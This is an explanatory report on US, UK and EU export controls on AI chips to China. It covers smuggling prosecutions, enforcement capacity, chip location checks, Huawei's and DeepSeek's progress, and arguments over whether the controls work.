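Most known schemes combine a false end user with resale through a third country. A company outside China orders servers for a data centre it claims to run, and some or all of them go to China. The buyer may be a shell company or a real cloud business. A real business is harder to detect because it can show inspectors some of the chips it bought.

Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of these chips, so dealers inside China can operate fairly openly. The final user may not own the chips. According to Chinese financing filings cited in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them to the AI company Moonshot. Moonshot disputes this.

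### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false documents and dummy servers set up to deceive inspectors.

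Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the alleged scheme began around 2024 and involved about $2.5 billion worth of technology. A company in Southeast Asia posed as the customer. Epoch AI notes that the indictment expressly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the servers the company ordered went there.

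Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment.

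The servers' power needs should have raised doubts early. Grunewald identifies the customer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and calculates that the servers it reportedly received would need more than 100 megawatts. All of Thailand's data centres together have a capacity of only a few hundred megawatts.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US investigators want to know whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China. It imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, for $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

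Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were in each. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The missing 50,000 chips are therefore a reason to investigate, and the warehouse records could settle much of the dispute.

According to the Department of Justice's timeline (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

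Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on to import another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The chips may have come from a server maker or from orders already on the way. BIS could have closed both routes by adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but had not done so by 10 November 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*).

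*Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that nobody had announced charges in the Megaspeed case by mid-November. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports that there were restricted racks in a Chinese data centre with links to her.

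The handling of the case is also in dispute. Senior House Democrats gave the commerce secretary until 1 December to produce records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The explanation is plausible, since two investigations can interfere with each other, but it does not account for why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for so long.

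### Smaller cases and corporate penalties

The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Several of the cases are much smaller than the Super Micro case. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 of the company's H100s reached China. Other American cases involve about 1,600 H100s that went through ALX Solutions in California and 400 A100s that went through Janford Realtor in Florida.

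The largest corporate penalties in the chip industry have been for exports of the tools used to design and make chips. The design-software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that reached SMIC through South Korea. This penalty was twice the value of the shipments, which is the legal maximum.

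The Justice Department also says that Commerce's penalties have increased eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but it gives no amounts. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so if the claim refers to total penalties, they would have to exceed $5 billion. The claim may instead refer to an average or to a selected period.

### Who enforces the rules

| | Enforcers | Maximum prison sentence | Chip-smuggling cases |
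|---|---|---|---|
| **US** | BIS, FBI, Justice Department | 20 years | 17 defendants in six investigations |
| **UK** | HM Revenue and Customs, Border Force, Crown Prosecution Service | 10 years | No published count |
| **EU** | National customs and prosecutors | Varies; in Germany normally 5 years, longer for organised gangs | No published count |

American courts can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a civil violation, BIS can demand up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. British courts can impose an unlimited fine. EU law requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and leaves the amounts to member states.

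BIS has a small budget for the scale of its work. In mid-2025 its annual budget was $191 million, of which roughly $55 million went to enforcement. By comparison, CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise the total to $313 million for 2026, but Congress provided about $235 million.

HM Revenue and Customs enforces controls on every kind of controlled export, and it often offers companies a "compound settlement", which lets them pay to avoid prosecution. In May 2025 it announced a £1.16 million settlement for breaches of the Russia sanctions, without naming the exporter. Settlements save the cost of a trial and encourage companies to report their own mistakes. But when officials withhold the exporter's name and most of the facts, other exporters learn little about what went wrong.

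The best-known European prosecutions also concern Russia. In 2024 a court in Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months for supplying electronic components to a Russian drone maker. No British or EU case over AI accelerators has been as widely publicised. This is weak evidence of compliance, because Britain began listing these chips only in April 2024 and most EU countries only in November 2025.

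EU customs officers enforce export controls under 27 sets of penalties, one for each member state. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, has no general power to prosecute export-control offences.

### What sellers should check

In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS tells sellers of AI chips to find out who owns a new customer, when it was founded and where the chips will run. It advises extra attention to companies founded after October 2022, when the controls began, that have no record in the business, and to data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling for their orders. British and EU guidance also warns about customers who are vague about the end use or whose delivery route makes no commercial sense.

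A seller should record the answers and stop the sale if they do not make sense. Checking paperwork may not be enough, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set up dummy servers.

Outsiders or unusual orders have exposed several schemes. Commerce says it identified Megaspeed by monitoring suspicious activity. Singapore began its main fraud investigation after an anonymous tip, and engineers took apart a Huawei accelerator and found TSMC's die inside. In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged suspects over Nvidia B300 servers, 64 of which went through Japan. The authorities stopped 56 of those because of problems with the documents, but 74 servers in all reached China, according to *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026).

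Since tips matter so much, CNAS recommends paying for them. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. A bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025 would create a similar scheme for export controls.

### Could chips report where they are?

A location check would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

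maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer, so the method can rule out a distant country even though it cannot pinpoint the chip.

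The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require listed AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported, starting 180 days after the act became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere unauthorised or tampered with. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill lapses on 3 January 2027 if it has not become law by then.

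CNAS argues that BIS could already make regular location checks a condition of export licences, so the bill may not be necessary. That option has become more useful since November, when BIS began to require licences for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. In May, CNAS (2026) recommended location checks again, arguing that the chip shortage makes smuggling more harmful to legitimate buyers.

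Nvidia objected in August 2025 that mandatory hardware controls would give hackers a way in. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier, citing American proposals to track chips. Chinese officials fear that the United States could use such features to spy on customers or switch their chips off.

Supporters reply that a location check needs only a signed response and its timing, and does not have to read the customer's data or be able to disable the chip. In December 2025, Nvidia itself announced optional software that can estimate a chip's location this way, which weakens the objection that the idea is unsafe in principle. Compulsory checks are still riskier than optional ones, because a flaw would affect every customer.

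China's objection is harder to answer, since a Chinese customer cannot easily confirm that a chip has no other hidden functions. But the location check is mainly meant for chips that should not be in China. Its practical limits are more serious. It does not show who is using a chip, and a smuggler can keep the chip offline. BIS would then know only that the owner had failed to prove where the chip was, though that would be enough to stop further sales to the owner. In the Megaspeed case, investigators could have started with a list of chips that had not reported their locations instead of searching warehouses.

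### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case involves $390 million in transactions, according to CNAS. One defendant is the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner, and Grunewald reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

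Fraud law lets Singapore act without adopting the American chip rules. But prosecutors must prove that the buyer deceived the seller, so the approach may fail if the seller knew where the servers were going.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, to get a permit and notify the government at least 30 days ahead. This gives customs officers a reason to stop an undeclared shipment, even if the American seller believed the chips would stay in Johor.

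BIS nevertheless added both countries to its licence list in November. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion. Neither government can therefore tell what it must do to get off the list.

The new licence requirement may also push smuggling towards Europe. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported on 8 December that smugglers were looking for chips there. A British or German company can still buy H100s without an American licence. If it lies about keeping them and exports them instead, customs officers in Felixstowe or Hamburg may have the last chance to stop the shipment.

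## What the controls have achieved

Chinese buyers still pay smugglers for American chips, so the controls are keeping some chips out of China. This does not show that the controls achieve what governments want, because governments have at least four aims and each needs its own evidence.

| Aim | Evidence that would bear on it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Chinese military AI** | Which chips military laboratories use, and which projects a shortage has delayed | Buyers with military ties still get restricted chips |
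| **Keep a lead in advanced AI** | Computing power and model quality in each country | Large US lead in computing power, small lead in models |
| **Slow Chinese chipmaking** | Output, speed and dependence on foreign parts | Output is growing but is far below Nvidia's |
| **Protect allied supply** | Waiting times for allied buyers, and their dependence on Chinese materials | Little direct evidence |

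Officials cite the military aim most, but the controls are probably least effective there. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found restricted Nvidia chips bundled into larger contracts in China. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, or roughly 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. That is a tiny share of the smuggling trade, but a weapons laboratory may not need more. Such a laboratory could also match 500 H100s with about 1,000 of Huawei's newest chips, less than 0.1% of the company's output this year. Public evidence does not show whether a lack of chips has delayed any Chinese military project.

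During a shortage, chips and memory stacks that China cannot buy are available to other buyers, including allies. But China can also withhold materials. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

### Computing power in China and the United States

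Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and ship them from there, so customs records show roughly where they go. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Yam News reports that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips, so its average chip is just over half as powerful as the world average.

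In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the chips could draw. Assuming that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time, they estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

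SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028.

These comparisons can understate the computing power available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Grunewald estimates that these make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

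### Huawei's output and quality

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is half the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power equals about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory is easiest to see chip by chip:

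| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Ascend 950PR** | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| **Ascend 910C** | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stockpiled or smuggled |
| **Ascend 950DT** | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| **Ascend 950DT** | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips, with more than 40% of the computing power, therefore rely on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. This scenario is pessimistic for Huawei because it excludes chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR.

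The other limit is manufacturing. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC cannot buy the lithography machines it would need to catch up.

Other Chinese designers are also improving. Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Results on benchmarks chosen by the maker are weak evidence of overall performance, and even a good design needs a factory to produce it and a supply of memory.

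### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

The best evidence that Huawei's chips work commercially comes from DeepSeek. The company said on 1 December that its V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial customer traffic on Ascend 950s, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first word was 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens, or word fragments, a second for each user. Most of the input was cached, which reduced the computation needed.

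An Ascend 950DT had 33% of an unnamed competing chip's throughput when reading prompts and 42% when writing answers, according to *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. If the competitor was one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek's code also supports, the gap in real use is smaller than the gap in TPP scores. The 950DT also has faster memory than an H100, and TPP does not measure memory speed.

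The chip generated about 118 yuan in revenue an hour, compared with 318 for the competitor. *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), a second article from the same site, 中财网, presents this as a cost advantage, but that is true only if the Ascend costs less than about 37% as much as the competitor to buy and run. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which would favour Nvidia if Chinese companies could buy B300s legally.

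TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and they would have about as much computing power as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to run models on them and has no current plans to use them for training.

Training on Huawei's chips has proved harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on them but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. By June 2026 Huawei's chips could refine a DeepSeek model after its main training, but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole, according to Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s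 AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

### Why the models are so close

Most leading Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download them. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January.

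A lead of seven to one in computing power and a lead of three months in models can both be real, for several reasons.

**Training one model takes only a small part of a country's chips.** If training a leading model takes 100,000 H100s for three months, it would occupy 2% to 4% of China's total computing power, which estimates from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress put at 2.7 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. A shortage has more effect on how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although low prices also explain part of that gap.

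An AI developer that follows others spends less than the one in the lead. It can read published research, study open models, train on the outputs of stronger models and avoid repeating some of the leader's failed experiments.

**Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag.** *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The trend also depends on the measure. The same analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a gap of nearly ten months in December 2024 that had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

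The small gap in models does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would be if their developers could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. In January, some Chinese technology leaders lowered expectations of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

### The case that controls work

The premise of the argument is that advanced AI needs many good chips. The Institute for Progress points out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Critics reply that DeepSeek and others have done well with fewer chips. But more efficient methods also help companies with more hardware, so efficiency alone does not cancel those companies' advantage.

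The next premise is that China cannot make up the shortage itself. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this is greatly overstated for Huawei's total output, since a hundredfold increase from 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship in 2026. Nvidia's lead is still large, but the claim is roughly right only for chips with Chinese-made HBM, where the lead is about 200 to one.

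Supporters must also show that the controls caused the shortage. The best evidence that the controls make a difference is that Huawei took TSMC's dies and combined them with Korean memory when it could get them, through orders that Sophgo is suspected of placing for it. This shows what Huawei would buy without the controls. SMIC would probably trail TSMC anyway, but Huawei would not have to use SMIC if it could order from TSMC.

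Finally, the delay has to matter. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. A delay of a few years is valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but only if the United States and its allies use the time well.

### The case that controls speed up self-reliance

Jensen Huang argues that the controls send Nvidia's Chinese customers, and their money, to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading supplier, though the estimate excludes smuggled chips. But Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company shelved a worldwide launch of its AI chips because of demand at home. More orders will not increase Huawei's output until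 its suppliers can make more memory and processors.

The argument is stronger on software. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and engineers who improve the code. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI agrees that such a cycle could develop, but considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's and notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

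Supporters of this view also say that China does not need individual chips as powerful as Nvidia's. *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* argues that Huawei can join many weaker chips into one powerful system. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips this year and 15,488 next year, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72. But data moving between distant chips has to cross shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well those links handle heavy traffic. One 8,192-chip system would also use 2.5% of the year's 950DT chips.

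The conclusion is that the United States will lose its influence as China becomes independent. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American limits on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei could not meet demand a year later, which suggests that the claim was premature.

So far, the controls seem to have sped up China's progress in software more than in chip production. The coming year will be a better test. If Huawei's output keeps rising after the foreign memory runs out, Huang's case will look much stronger. If output falls, the memory controls of December 2024 will probably be the main reason.

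### How China has responded

The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying American chips and helped them use domestic ones. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* describes a Financial Times report that local governments have also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres with domestic chips, which use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. The subsidy makes the chips cheaper to run but does not increase the number Huawei can make.

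China's strongest countermeasure is its control of minerals. In December 2024 it generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. China suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to the American military remains. The short extension lets China bring back the wider ban within weeks if relations worsen.

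This pressure appears to have worked at least once. According to SemiAnalysis, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in 2025 that the US had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to restart Chinese shipments of key materials. The US was now treating the chip controls as something it could trade, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the chips are too dangerous to sell.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The draft would therefore not affect most foreign users of Chinese models, but it would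 give the government more control over what Chinese companies build abroad. Until the final list takes effect, those companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### What the controls cost

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, and it sold none of the chips in China. But its revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1% from the previous quarter and was 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs. Demand elsewhere has made up for most of the loss. A smaller company that depends on China may not find other customers.

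No government has published the total cost of complying with the controls. Much of that cost is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a start-up with sales of £2 million pays £60,000 a year for someone to classify products and check customers, that is 3% of its revenue, while the same expense would be a negligible share for a company as large as Arm.

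American policy also burdens British companies. Graphcore, for example, lost business in China, and British cloud companies now need licences for data centres in Malaysia.

Some European companies have gained from the controls. Epoch AI reports that Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that join chips together, earned 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies cannot buy the best lithography machines, so they are investing in other ways to improve their chips.

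### What British and European controls add

Every chip that reaches the TPP of 6,000 in the British and European lists of late 2025 also exceeds the American limit of 4,800. The British and European entry therefore restricts additional chips only if they fall outside American jurisdiction, and almost no advanced accelerators do. The entry does very little to reduce China's computing power beyond what US law already does on paper.

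The main value of the British and European lists is in enforcement. British and German customs officers enforce their countries' laws, so without a domestic entry they would have much weaker grounds for stopping an H100 on its way to Shanghai. That matters more now that smugglers are looking for chips in Europe. The lists also apply to sales that need no American licence, such as an H100 server bound for India, and they would remain if the United States relaxed its rules. The reversals over the Diffusion Rule and the H20 show that this can happen quickly.

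However, exporters have to classify the same chip twice and sometimes apply for two licences. This extra work is reasonable if officials use their power to stop suspicious shipments, but neither Britain nor the EU publishes enough about its decisions to show whether they do.

European governments have more influence over equipment than over chips. American companies have 85% of the market for chip design, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, but Europe has ASML, which makes lithography machines. Europe is also strong in hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon directly, copper pad to copper pad. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to stack processors and so fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. The main suppliers include Besi and Austria's EV Group, and in September 2026 Epoch AI found that their bonding machines were not under export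 control.

Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an AI accelerator until 2030, so a European control could still take effect in time. It would also harm chipmakers that use bonding for ordinary memory, and would cost Besi much of its Chinese revenue. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, so Europe may not have this advantage for long.
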